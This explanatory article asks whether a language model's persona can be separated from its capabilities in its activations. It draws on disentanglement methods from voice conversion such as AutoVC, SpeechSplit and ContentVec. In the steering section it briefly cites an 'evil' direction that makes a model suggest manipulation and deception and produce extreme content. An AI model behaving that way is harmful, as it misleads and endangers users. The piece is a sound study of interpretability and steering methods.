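# Can a Model's Persona Be Separated from Its Capabilities in Its Representations? The Evidence from Voice Conversion and Language Models

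## What would it mean to separate a persona from capabilities?

Voice conversion changes a recording of one person speaking so that it sounds like someone else saying the same words. Designers of these systems therefore treat a recording as a combination of several factors, or sources of variation: the content (the words or sounds), the speaker, and the prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of the delivery). If the part of the system that should carry only content also carries traces of the original speaker, the result sounds partly like the original speaker.

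Language models pose a similar problem. A model's persona is the character it presents to the user, including its traits, manner and apparent identity. Its capabilities are what it is able to do, which researchers measure by its success on tasks of knowledge or reasoning. A developer might want a warmer tutor that still solves the same equations, or might want to remove a habit of flattery without reducing the model's knowledge of chemistry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers turn raw models into usable ones, gives a small example of a change in persona that left another behavior intact. Researchers trained one small model into sarcastic, caring and poetic versions, among others, and asked each where to buy steroids. The poetic version answered with a remark about rivers carving stone, but it declined to help, as did all the others.

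It is harder to tell whether the poetic version also does long division as well as before, partly because the comparison with speech is not exact. A listener can label both the speaker and the content of a single recording, and a reader can label the persona of a single response in the same way. But a capability, such as being good at mathematics, is a disposition that shows only over many tasks, so a single response can't be labelled with it.

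### Activations, directions and what researchers do with them

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which part of an AI system could count as a mind, describes how this works in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each block first runs an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network that works on one position alone. Both steps update the same running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers for one token at one layer are called an activation. In the 40-layer Qwen model that Yap (2026) used for experiments on agents in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, each activation has 2,048 numbers. Speech networks have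 activations too. HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech, has an activation of 768 numbers for each short slice of sound.

An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, which researchers write as a vector v of length one. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h lies along the direction, and is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Many properties of text seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions. A persona direction is one along which a trait such as flattery grows stronger or weaker. Researchers usually find it by subtracting the average activation without the trait from the average activation with it. Some properties, such as the identities of forty speakers, need several independent directions, which together span a subspace.

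A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, without changing the model. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, so its weights are a direction, r, and its score for an activation h is r·h plus a constant.

Steering does not. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

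The number α sets the strength. With a direction for "evil", in Lambert's description, the model gives slightly less ethical advice at 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Erasure removes whatever lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Erasure sets every activation's component along v to zero. This removes any difference between personas along v, so a probe that relied on v alone can no longer tell them apart. Steering shifts all activations by the same amount, so two personas that differed before still differ afterwards.

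### Reading apart and changing apart

Calling persona and capability separate may mean that researchers can find them in different parts of the activation, using one probe for the persona and another for the skill. It may instead mean that an intervention can change the persona without changing the model's test scores. Neither claim implies the other.

Published arguments move rather freely between claims about changing a persona independently and claims about geometry. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) reports manipulating a model's personality vectors without destroying its syntax or logic, and takes this as a sign that personality and intelligence "occupy distinct subspaces". A model could keep its logic under a moderate push because the logic depends on other directions, but also because the push was small relative to the signal, or because the network holds the same information in several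 places.

Closer tests show that being able to read a concept from a model's representations is poor evidence that the concept can be changed on its own. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran sentences with known labels for grammatical voice, tense, sentiment and subject area through two small language models. It then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. By the usual correlational tests, most features responded to a single concept. The researchers then steered with the best feature for each concept and used probes at the last layer to measure what else changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the summed changes in the unrelated ones, and its averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Because the score sums changes across several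 unrelated concepts, a value below one does not mean that any single one changed more than the intended concept, but the features were plainly less selective than the correlational tests had suggested. Steering with two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features acted independently even though each affected several concepts.

Yap gives a sharper case, having trained probes for five traits of an AI agent, including eagerness to use tools and calibration towards risk. The probes for these two did about equally well, with R² (the share of variation a probe accounts for) of 0.792 and 0.795. Steering along the tool-use direction raised the number of tool calls the agent made on its own initiative by 0.39 standard deviations. Steering along the risk direction did not raise this number at any strength, and mostly suppressed action. At the best setting,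 the agent made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, against 38% without steering. Although the two directions were almost at right angles, both cut the agent's requests for help from the user by similar amounts. The two traits looked distinct when probed, but risk calibration could not be steered in its own right.

Probes can also err in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier, more general finding for language from amnesic probing, a 2021 method that deletes the information a probe has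 found and measures the damage to the task. It showed that how well a probe reads a property does not necessarily match how much the model relies on it.

Both kinds of error can make a persona look more separable from capabilities than it is. If a probe finds the persona in activations the model doesn't use, erasing it there will leave both the model's mathematical ability and its persona intact. If the mathematics depends on activations where no probe detects it, a persona direction will look free of mathematics when it is not. Personality studies have already found a gap between detecting a trait and steering it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found its directions useful for detecting traits, but their power to steer depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode them. In small Llama models, *The Steerable Self* got the most consistent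 results from adding a trait vector, while steering along a probe's direction was less reliable.

### Four measures

There are at least good measures of whether a persona and capabilities can be read separately from a model's activations. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines four and tries them on a text model and on HuBERT. To apply them, one splits each activation into a part inside the subspace proposed to represent a factor, such as the persona, and a part outside it, then trains probes on each part.

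Retention is the accuracy with which a probe reads the factor from inside the subspace. It ranges from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label up to the accuracy on the whole activation, since a part cannot hold more linearly readable information than the whole. Leakage is the accuracy with which a probe reads the same factor from outside the subspace. It has the same range, but lower is better. A subspace with high retention and low leakage contains the factor.

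Purity and interference are both error rates for a probe that tries to read a second factor, such as a mathematics skill. Purity is the error rate when the probe reads only the first factor's subspace. Higher purity is better. At best it is as high as guessing would give, and at worst it is as low as on the whole activation. Interference is the error rate outside that subspace, after the first factor has been erased. Lower interference is better. At best it is no higher than on the whole activation, and at worst the probe can only guess.

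Suppose, with invented figures, that a model works through 1,000 arithmetic problems, half in the persona of a pirate and half as a plain assistant, and that each problem calls for one of four operations in equal shares. From the whole activation a probe names the persona correctly 96% of the time and the operation 90% of the time. The limits for a proposed persona subspace are then these:

| Measure | What the probe reads, and where | Best case | Worst case |
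|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | persona, inside the subspace (accuracy) | 96% | 50% |
| Leakage | persona, outside it (accuracy) | 50% | 96% |
| Purity | operation, inside the subspace (error) | 75% | 10% |
| Interference | operation, outside it (error) | 10% | 75% |

High retention alone is weak evidence of separation. Naowarat and colleagues found a direction in the text model BERT from which a probe could predict a person's gender with 99.3% accuracy, but a second probe could predict it with 98.7% accuracy from the rest of the representation. If the pirate persona is spread out in the same way, erasing one subspace will leave most of it intact.

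The second pair of measures also depends on whether one starts from persona or arithmetic. A two-way choice of persona may need only one direction, which can encode little else. Four arithmetic operations need more directions, and a larger subspace is more likely to overlap with the persona. So the arithmetic subspace may contain information about persona even if the persona subspace contains none about arithmetic, and a careful study would measure both.

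Interference comes closest to measuring whether persona and capability can be changed separately, because it concerns activations after an erasure. But it still measures only what a probe can read from those activations. Even when interference is at its best value of 10%, and a probe can tell as well as before that a problem calls for division, the model may divide badly, since naming the operation is only a small part of the skill. Measuring a capability therefore also requires the model's score on a mathematics test before and after the erasure.

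### A worked example

Let v be a persona direction and r the direction of a linear read-out for a mathematics skill, both of length one and both at the same layer. Steering by α changes the read-out from r·h to

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

so it moves by α(r·v). For two vectors of length one, r·v is the cosine of the angle between them. If they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, the cosine is 0 and no push along v, however hard, moves the read-out. If the cosine is 0.2, which is an angle of about 78 degrees, a push of 5 units moves it by 5 × 0.2 = 1. Erasure follows the same arithmetic: for an activation that scores 5 along the persona direction, removing that component lowers the skill read-out by 1.

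Whether a shift of 1 matters depends on how much the read-out varies from one problem to the next. It hardly matters if the standard deviation is 10, but it is a shift of two standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.5. In theory, the overlap is easy to remove. The vector v − 0.2r is orthogonal to r, and adding 5 times that vector still moves the activation 4.8 units along the original persona direction.

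Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, extend the sum to every direction one would rather leave alone. If steering turns h into x, the unintended change along another direction f is f·(x − h), and the average of its square over all such directions is what they call collateral damage. (In the literature on erasure the same phrase is a name for interference.)

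Cosines of 0.2 and more do occur, at least between traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that agreeableness had a cosine of 0.25 with extraversion, 0.33 with conscientiousness, 0.37 with openness and −0.55 with neuroticism. Pushing the activation 5 units towards agreeableness would thus also move it almost 3 units against the neuroticism direction. Small cosines easily arise by chance. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size (1/√2,048). The cosine between Yap's tool-use and risk directions was −0.017, about what chance would give.

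### Why a right angle at one layer is not enough

Scores along two directions can depend on each other in the data even when the directions are orthogonal. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with points spread evenly over a sphere. The axes are orthogonal, but on a sphere of radius one, a point that lies 0.9 along one axis can lie at most 0.44 along another, so knowing the first score narrows the possible values of the second.

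For steering, the larger difficulty is that the model's answer comes out many layers after the push, and those layers are not linear. For example, a unit in a later layer might subtract the persona score from the skill score and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Thresholds like this are common in networks. For a problem with a skill score of 3 and a persona score of 0, the unit outputs 3. Pushing the persona score up by 5 makes the difference −2, so the unit outputs 0. For another problem, with a skill score of 9, the same push lowers the output from 9 to 4. The outputs change even though the two directions were orthogonal and the skill score did not move at the layer of the push. If the unit only subtracted, one could calculate the shift in advance and add it back. But the threshold erases the signal for the first problem and only shrinks it for the second, so no fixed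 correction repairs both.

A more realistic version of the problem arises in attention, where the network compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to decide which of them to draw on. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue that steering vectors disrupt this matching and shift attention from relevant tokens to less informative ones, and that this is a primary cause of the damage steering does to reasoning and retrieval. Steering toward a pirate persona might therefore make the model attend less to the numbers in an arithmetic problem, even if it left every arithmetic direction at the steered layer unchanged.

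The angle between two attributes' directions also depends on the layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for the same two attributes ranged from nearly orthogonal at some layers to strongly opposed at others. An experimenter who chooses a layer because the directions are nearly orthogonal there is selecting one of several patterns of interference.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how well the angle predicts side effects in practice. They steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a judge model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of it 23%. One reason is that the cosine is symmetric, while the side effects often were not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose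 more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

Ong and colleagues also tried the quantity from the worked example, the dot product of a steering direction with a probe's direction. It ranked the side effects with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34. First carrying the steering direction forward through four or five layers, using a linear map fitted on ordinary text, raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.27 and 0.39. The true shift in activations, measured after steering, did only modestly better than the map, so the non-linearity of those layers cannot be the main source of the error, which Ong and colleagues attribute mostly to the probes.

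A more direct test is to make trait directions exactly orthogonal and see whether steering one still changes the others. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) did this for five personality traits in two models of about eight billion parameters. In the Llama model, steering with the original openness direction raised judged openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. After the directions were made orthogonal, steering still raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, and fluency also fell. *PERSONA* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its trait vectors were nearly orthogonal from the start, and steering one while holding another fixed had negligible effects across traits at several layers.

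The disagreement may come partly from the scoring. Bhandari and colleagues used a language model as judge, and if it wrongly scores open, curious answers as calm, the scores will show a link between the traits even if the steered model has none. Both experiments also tested whether one trait could be separated from another, not whether a persona could be separated from a skill. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the coupling to training text, in which some traits tend to appear together. Pirate speech and arithmetic don't, so a persona may be easier to separate from a skill than from another trait.

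## How do voice conversion systems pull content, speaker and prosody apart?

Researchers who look for persona directions usually search the activations of a language model that has already been trained. Designers of voice conversion systems can instead train a network to put content, speaker and prosody in separate codes.

Older systems mostly learned to map the sounds of one voice to those of another from parallel data, which are recordings of two people reading the same sentences. *Reimagining Speech* (Bargum, Serafin and Erkut, 2023) reviews 123 studies from 2017 to 2023 and describes the pipeline that deep learning made common. The system extracts the linguistic content and the speaker's timbre separately, combines the content with a target speaker's timbre, and turns the result back into a sound wave. This works without parallel data, which is hard to collect.

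Without parallel data, there is no recording of the target speaker saying the source sentence to use as the correct output in training. Many systems instead train an autoencoder to rebuild existing recordings. Its encoder compresses a recording into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the recording from the code and a label for the speaker. To convert a voice, the system keeps the code and swaps in the target speaker's label. If the code holds only content, the decoder produces the same words in the new voice. If the code also holds information about the original speaker, it conflicts with the new label. Training on reconstruction alone doesn't prevent this, because the code and the label always come from the same speaker during training. The methods below differ mainly in how they keep speaker information out of the code.

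### Training against a speaker classifier

Chou, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations*, added a classifier that learns to name the speaker from the code. Training alternates between the two sides. The classifier's weights change to make it more accurate, and then the encoder's weights change to make it less accurate, while the encoder and decoder also keep the reconstruction close to the original. The encoder and decoder minimise

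L = L_rec − λ L_cls

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, L_cls is the classifier's error, and λ sets how much weight the second term gets. Because of the minus sign, a code that confuses the classifier lowers the total.

The classifier term's weight, λ, has to stay small. The autoencoder had trouble rebuilding speech at all when the term was present from the start, so Chou and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 0.01 over the first 50,000 training batches.

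To measure how much speaker information remained, they trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished codes. It identified the speaker correctly 91.6% of the time without the adversarial training and 45.1% with it. Adversarial training removed much of the speaker information, but the classifier was still right about nine times as often as chance, which was 5% with 20 speakers. One likely reason is that the encoder trains only against the current version of one classifier, and a new one can pick up cues that the first missed.

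The converted speech sounded better than one might expect from the 45.1%, partly because of a second stage of training. The first stage produced blurry spectra, so Chou and colleagues trained another network to add fine detail, and rewarded it when an additional classifier recognised the output as the target speaker. In a listening test, this stage clearly improved both naturalness and similarity to the target. But it left the encoder unchanged, so the code still contained as much speaker information as before. Convincing converted speech is therefore weak evidence that the code contains no speaker information.

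### AutoVC and the information bottleneck

A year later Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *AUTOVC*, dropped the classifier and relied on the size of the code. Their system, AutoVC, has three parts:

- A speaker encoder turns a recording into 256 numbers that describe the voice. The researchers trained it beforehand on 3,549 speakers, so that recordings of one person give similar numbers and recordings of different people give different ones.
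- A content encoder receives the recording as a spectrogram, which lists the energy in 80 frequency bands for each frame of 16 milliseconds. It outputs 64 numbers for every 32 frames, or about half a second of speech. The spectrogram has 2,560 numbers over the same stretch.
- A decoder rebuilds the spectrogram from the two outputs.

"Content" has a wide meaning here. Qian and colleagues use it for everything in speech that doesn't depend on the speaker, which includes prosody.

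During training, the content encoder receives one recording and the speaker encoder receives another by the same person. The content encoder and decoder learn to minimise the squared difference between the rebuilt spectrogram and the original. A second loss term penalises any difference between the content encoder's code for the rebuilt speech and its code for the original. At conversion time, the speaker encoder receives a recording of the target speaker instead.

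An example with invented figures shows why this removes the speaker. Suppose a stretch of speech contains 100 units of information, 20 about the speaker and 80 about everything else. If the code has room for 100 units, the encoder can copy the whole recording into it, speaker included, and the reconstruction will be perfect. If the code has room for 80, the reconstruction can still be perfect, but only if all 80 units hold information the decoder can't get elsewhere. The decoder already gets the speaker from the speaker encoder, so using any of that room for the speaker raises the error. The method therefore depends on choosing the right width for this narrow code, which is called the information bottleneck. With room for 90 units, the code could keep 10 units of speaker information without raising the error, and with room for only 60, it would lose 20 of the other 80 units as well.

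When the width is exactly right, a decoder that reconstructs speech well will also convert it well. During conversion, the decoder receives a description of the target speaker and a code that contains no trace of the source speaker. It would receive the same kind of input if it were reconstructing a recording the target had made. Since the inputs don't distinguish conversion from reconstruction, the quality of the output can't differ between them.

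### What the theorem guarantees

Qian and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. It assumes that every speaker produces the same amount of information, and also that:

- the speaker encoder gives identical outputs for all recordings of one person;
- it gives different outputs for different people;
- speech is a stationary random process in which each frame depends only on a fixed number of earlier frames, with a finite set of possible values;
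- the code has length n = ⌊n\* + T^(2/3)⌋, where T is the number of frames and n\* is the shortest length that can encode the speech once the speaker is known.

Under these conditions, there is an encoder and a decoder whose training loss goes to zero as the recording length T grows. The distribution of their converted speech also approaches that of the target's real speech as T grows, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when the two distributions are identical) divided by T.

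This guarantee is limited. It establishes that a good encoder and decoder exist, but training might not find them. Real speaker encoders also give slightly different outputs for different recordings of the same person. And because the guarantee is an average per frame, the code can still leak the speaker's identity. The proof shows that the code's information about the speaker, divided by the number of frames T, goes to zero as T grows. Identifying one of 40 speakers takes only about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) however long the recording is, and 5.3 divided by T also goes to zero, so a code that fully identified the speaker would satisfy this condition. The code is also allowed to be long enough to include this information. For 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds, it can be T^(2/3) = 100 symbols longer than the shortest possible code, and six binary symbols are enough to identify one of 40 speakers.

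### The bottleneck test

Qian and colleagues found some leakage when they tested the effect of bottleneck width. They compared AutoVC with a narrower and a wider version on 40 speakers, training a classifier with three hidden layers to identify the speaker from each code.

| | Narrow | Chosen | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the code per half-second of speech | 8 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Reconstruction error | 34.6 | 8.59 | 3.85 |
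| Speaker classification accuracy | 7.5% | 12.0% | 70.5% |

The pattern fits the argument. The wide code has nearly as many numbers as the spectrogram and keeps most of the speaker. The chosen code has one thirty-second of that size, and accuracy falls from 70.5% to 12.0%, while the error stays much closer to the wide version's than to the narrow one's. (The wide version also trained without the second term of the loss, so width may not explain the whole difference.)

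Still, 12.0% is almost five times the 2.5% expected by chance with 40 speakers. Even with the narrow code, which had lost much of the content, speaker identification accuracy was three times chance. None of the widths tested removed the speaker information while keeping the content intact.

The 12.0% figure could overestimate or underestimate leakage. Qian and colleagues scored the classifier on the same recordings they had trained it on, which usually inflates accuracy. Most speakers in this dataset also read different sentences, so a classifier could identify some of them by recognising what they said. But a better classifier might have extracted more information about the speaker from the same code.

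Qian and colleagues repeated the test on the 20 speakers that Chou and colleagues had used. Their classifier identified the speaker from AutoVC's code with 14.2% accuracy, against 45.1% for Chou and colleagues' adversarial code and 5% by chance. The two groups used different classifiers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Listeners also rated AutoVC's conversions as more natural. On a scale of 1 to 5, they scored above 3 for every combination of male and female speakers, while nearly all the scores for two earlier systems, including Chou and colleagues' system, were below 3. Natural speech scores about 4.5.

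AutoVC could also imitate speakers who weren't in its training data, given 20 seconds of their speech. Its output sounded noticeably less like the target when both the source and target speakers were new to it.

### SpeechSplit: three bottlenecks at once

AutoVC changes the timbre of the source speech but leaves its melody and timing largely unchanged. In *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), much the same team tried to divide what remained into words, pitch and rhythm, using a system called SpeechSplit. They use "content" more narrowly, to mean the words or sounds spoken.

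Timbre was comparatively easy to remove because a speaker label can replace it. Rhythm has no such label unless someone transcribes the speech and marks the length of each syllable. Software can extract a pitch contour, the rise and fall of the voice over time, but the contour also shows how long each voiced stretch lasts, so it contains some of the rhythm.

SpeechSplit has three encoders, which differ in what they receive and how narrow they are:

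| Encoder | Input | Timing distorted? | Width of its last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | spectrogram | no | 1 |
| Content | spectrogram | yes | 8 |
| Pitch | pitch contour, adjusted to a common average and range | yes | 32 |

The distortion, which Qian and colleagues call random resampling, cuts the input into pieces of about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and stretches or squeezes each piece by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The decoder receives all three codes and a speaker label, and has to rebuild the original spectrogram, including its timing.

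Only the rhythm encoder receives the undistorted timing, so it must pass the rhythm on for the reconstruction to be good. The rhythm code is too narrow to hold much else, and a pitch contour doesn't contain the words, so the words must come through the content encoder. The content encoder is also narrow, which leaves pitch to the pitch encoder. The decoder gets the timbre from the speaker label, so none of the codes needs to carry it.

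A theorem also supports this, under stricter conditions than AutoVC's. Content, rhythm, pitch and speaker must be statistically independent. Each code must have exactly enough capacity for its factor. The distortion must damage only the rhythm, and the pitch contour must contain all of the pitch information but only part of the rhythm information. If these conditions hold, the best possible reconstruction produces codes that each correspond to one factor. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in practice. Independence is the most doubtful, because English speakers tend to make stressed syllables both longer and higher in pitch, and some people habitually talk fast.

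The theorem could not establish whether SpeechSplit works, so the SpeechSplit paper also reports a listening test. For each factor, the test used 20 pairs of recordings in which two people read the same sentence. The pairs in the pitch test differed audibly in pitch, and those in the rhythm test differed greatly in length. SpeechSplit converted one, two or all three of rhythm, pitch and timbre. Listeners heard the source, the target and a conversion, and judged which of the two originals the conversion resembled more in a given factor, such as pitch. The conversion rate is the share of answers that chose the target. It was high for the factors that SpeechSplit had converted and low for the others. AutoVC had a high rate for timbre only.

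This is good evidence that SpeechSplit can change the factors one at a time, at least coarsely. A forced choice between two clearly different recordings wouldn't reveal a faint trace of the source's pitch in a converted sentence. Quality also fell as the number of changes grew. Listeners rated the untouched recordings 4.65 out of 5, pitch-only conversions 3.79, timbre-only conversions 3.40, and conversions of all three factors 2.79.

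### When a bottleneck is too wide

Qian and colleagues then deliberately widened the encoders. When the rhythm encoder was too wide, converting only the rhythm also changed the pitch and timbre, and converting only the pitch or only the timbre changed nothing. The rhythm code now carried the whole recording, and the decoder used it for everything. When the content encoder was too wide, rhythm could still be converted separately, because the distortion still kept the exact timing out of the content code. Converting only the pitch had little effect, but converting only the timbre still worked to some degree, which was not expected from the bottleneck argument.

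So a few widths determine whether the same architecture, trained on the same data with the same objective, separates the factors. Qian and colleagues call choosing these widths the hardest part of making SpeechSplit work. They chose them by setting one code's input to zero at a time and looking at the output. Without the rhythm input the spectrogram should be blank, without the content input it should show syllable-sized slots with no recognisable sounds, and without the pitch input the voice should be monotone. Among the models that behaved this way, they kept the one with the lowest training error. Because the model was selected for this behaviour, the published spectrograms with one factor missing are less independent evidence of separation than the listening test.

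Further experiments by Qian and colleagues show that the codes are less cleanly separated than their names suggest. When they replaced the learned rhythm code with simple measurements of timing, such as the loudness of the signal over time, the syllables came out in the right places but contained the wrong sounds. They conclude that a usable rhythm code needs some "anchor information" that links each slot to the sound that belongs in it, which means the rhythm code works partly because it retains a little content.

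The system also could not swap pitch directly, because a pitch contour from another recording has different timing. A second, smaller version of SpeechSplit, trained on pitch contours, first had to fit the contour to the source's rhythm.

### ContentVec: training on altered voices

By 2022 many researchers were building voice conversion on self-supervised speech models such as HuBERT, which are trained without transcripts. In HuBERT's training, an algorithm first sorts short slices of speech into clusters. The network then receives a recording with parts hidden and predicts which cluster each hidden slice belongs to. The resulting activations contain a lot of information about content, but they can also be used to identify the speaker with up to 81.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark.

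*ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changed this training in three places. First, it used an existing voice conversion system to turn all 960 hours of training speech into a single voice, and computed the cluster labels from the converted speech. These labels contained little information about the original speakers, so predicting them required little speaker information.

The second change was to feed each recording to the network twice, with the voice randomly altered in a different way each time. An algorithm multiplied or divided the frequencies of all the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) by one random factor of up to 1.4, and the pitch by another factor. It then applied a random equaliser. A person's voice depends heavily on the absolute frequencies of the formants, whereas the identity of a vowel depends more on the ratios between them, so scaling them all together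 changes the apparent speaker and mostly leaves the words alone. An extra term in the loss rewarded the network for giving the same slice similar activations in both versions, and penalised it for giving similar activations to different slices of one recording. Since every slice of a recording has the same speaker, information about the speaker doesn't help to tell them apart.

Finally, the part of the network that predicts the cluster labels received a description of the speaker directly. This reuses AutoVC's idea. If the labels still contain some trace of the speaker, the predictor can get it from that description, so the activations don't need to carry it.

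ContentVec reduced the accuracy of speaker identification by as much as 36% compared with a HuBERT model that had the same amount of repeated training. Content seemed to benefit, as the word error rate in speech recognition (the share of words a recogniser gets wrong) fell from 6.5% to 5.7%. Errors also fell, from 7.2% to 6.3%, on a test of whether the activations for a speech sound resembled those for the same sound from a different speaker more than those for another sound. Leaving out any one of the three changes worsened the results on this test. But performance fell on one task, finding a spoken search term in recordings, and Qian and colleagues list "slight content loss" among the limitations.

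The training also made a speaker's regional accent harder to identify. Whether this counts as success depends on whether accent is classed as speaker identity or content. Accent helps to identify a person, but it also affects how they pronounce particular sounds, so removing it removes some detail that another researcher might call content. The random alterations changed formants, pitch and sound colour, but did not change accent directly. Converting all the speech to one voice may account for the rest of the effect.

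### Codebooks as bottlenecks

The width of AutoVC's bottleneck is only a rough measure of how much its code can hold, because a single number with enough decimal places can store a great deal. Vector quantisation sets a firm limit. The system learns a codebook, a fixed list of K vectors, and replaces the activation for each slice of speech with the nearest entry. Only the entry's index is kept, which can carry at most log₂ K bits, or 5 bits for 32 entries and 12 bits for 4,096.

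In *Vevo*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used codebook size to separate timbre, style and content. Style here means how someone speaks, including prosody, accent and emotion. They quantised the activations of the 18th layer of a large HuBERT model with codebooks of different sizes, then trained a decoder on each version to produce speech in a target speaker's voice. The table gives their results, with the limit on information calculated from HuBERT's 50 slices per second. Similarity is the cosine between the outputs of a speaker recognition network, and pitch correlation compares the pitch of the converted speech with the source's.

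| Codebook entries | Most bits per second | Word error rate | Similarity to source speaker | Similarity to target speaker | Pitch correlation with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original activations) | no fixed limit | 5.3% | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.824 |
| 16,384 | 700 | 6.8% | 0.306 | 0.398 | 0.826 |
| 4,096 | 600 | 6.9% | 0.236 | 0.403 | 0.797 |
| 1,024 | 500 | 7.0% | 0.249 | 0.418 | 0.764 |
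| 32 | 250 | 9.7% | 0.161 | 0.426 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 200 | 13.2% | 0.146 | 0.441 | 0.672 |
| 8 | 150 | 21.8% | 0.109 | 0.392 | 0.675 |

With the original activations, the conversion failed because the output resembled the source speaker more than the target. Quantising the activations with a codebook of 16,384 entries made the output resemble the target more than the source. Timbre was lost first, and the pitch correlation didn't fall. Zhang and colleagues chose 4,096 entries for a code that should keep content and style, and 32 for one that should keep only content.

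Neither size gives a clean separation. With 4,096 entries, the converted speech had a similarity of 0.236 to the source speakers, compared with 0.087 for real recordings of the target speakers, so a clear trace of the source remains. With 32 entries the trace is fainter, but the word error rate has risen by about two fifths. Zhang and colleagues call the bottleneck a difficult trade-off and say their sizes may not be the best ones. The tokenizers in Amphion's public *Vevo* release have 32 and 8,192 entries, so the exact figure of 4,096 evidently wasn't critical.

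The figures for pitch are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the style is gone at 32 entries, yet the pitch correlation falls only from 0.797 to 0.706. It is still 0.675 at 8 entries, when the system gets more than a fifth of the words wrong. Perhaps a decoder can guess much of a pitch contour from the words and their timing, which would keep the correlation high even if the code didn't represent pitch directly.

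Vevo's bottleneck also works for a different reason from AutoVC's. AutoVC's code loses speaker information because the decoder receives it separately. Zhang and colleagues train Vevo's codebook to reconstruct HuBERT's activations from the codebook entries alone, with no separate description of the speaker, so the information that contributes least to an accurate reconstruction drops out first. This turned out to be timbre, because of a property of HuBERT's activations that the AutoVC theorem doesn't predict.

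The results also depend on how the codebook is built. K-means clustering, a simpler method, gave a source similarity of 0.150 at 1,024 entries, well below the 0.249 in the table, but its word error rate was 11.5% instead of 7.0%. Zhang and colleagues also used a version of HuBERT trained on transcripts, keeping only its most likely written character for each slice. This gave a word error rate of 7.8% and a source similarity of 0.125, both better than the figures for the 32-entry codebook, which has a similar number of symbols. Training with labels for the factor one wants to keep seems to help more than carefully choosing the codebook's size.

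Vevo converts speech in two steps. The first turns the 32-entry code into the 4,096-entry code, imitating the style of a reference recording, and the second turns the result into sound, imitating a reference timbre. Before the first step, the system merges repeated entries, so 7, 7, 7, 2, 9, 9 becomes 7, 2, 9. This removes information about how long each sound lasts, which a small codebook would otherwise preserve. Merging reduced the average error in the length of converted sentences from 1.7 seconds to 0.9 seconds.

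The system can also skip the first step and convert only the timbre. On ordinary recordings, this gave a similarity to the target speaker of 0.420. Imitating the target's style as well raised the similarity to 0.458, but the pitch correlation with the source fell from 0.686 to 0.485 and the word error rate rose from 3.0% to 7.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the first step generating its output one entry at a time. The gain in similarity suggests that speakers are recognisable partly by their style.

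### Current systems

Recent systems mostly combine these methods. *FreeCodec* (Zheng, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has separate encoders for content, prosody and speaker. The content and prosody encoders each have a codebook of only 256 entries. The prosody encoder receives only the lowest 20 frequency bands and produces about seven codes per second. For voice conversion, Zheng, Tu and colleagues also distorted the input during training, much as in SpeechSplit and ContentVec. The converted speech resembled the target speaker more closely than that of five other systems, with a similarity of 0.847. FACodec, which was trained with labels for speech sounds, pitch and speaker, reached only 0.553, but its word error rate was 2.8%, compared with 8.4% for FreeCodec.

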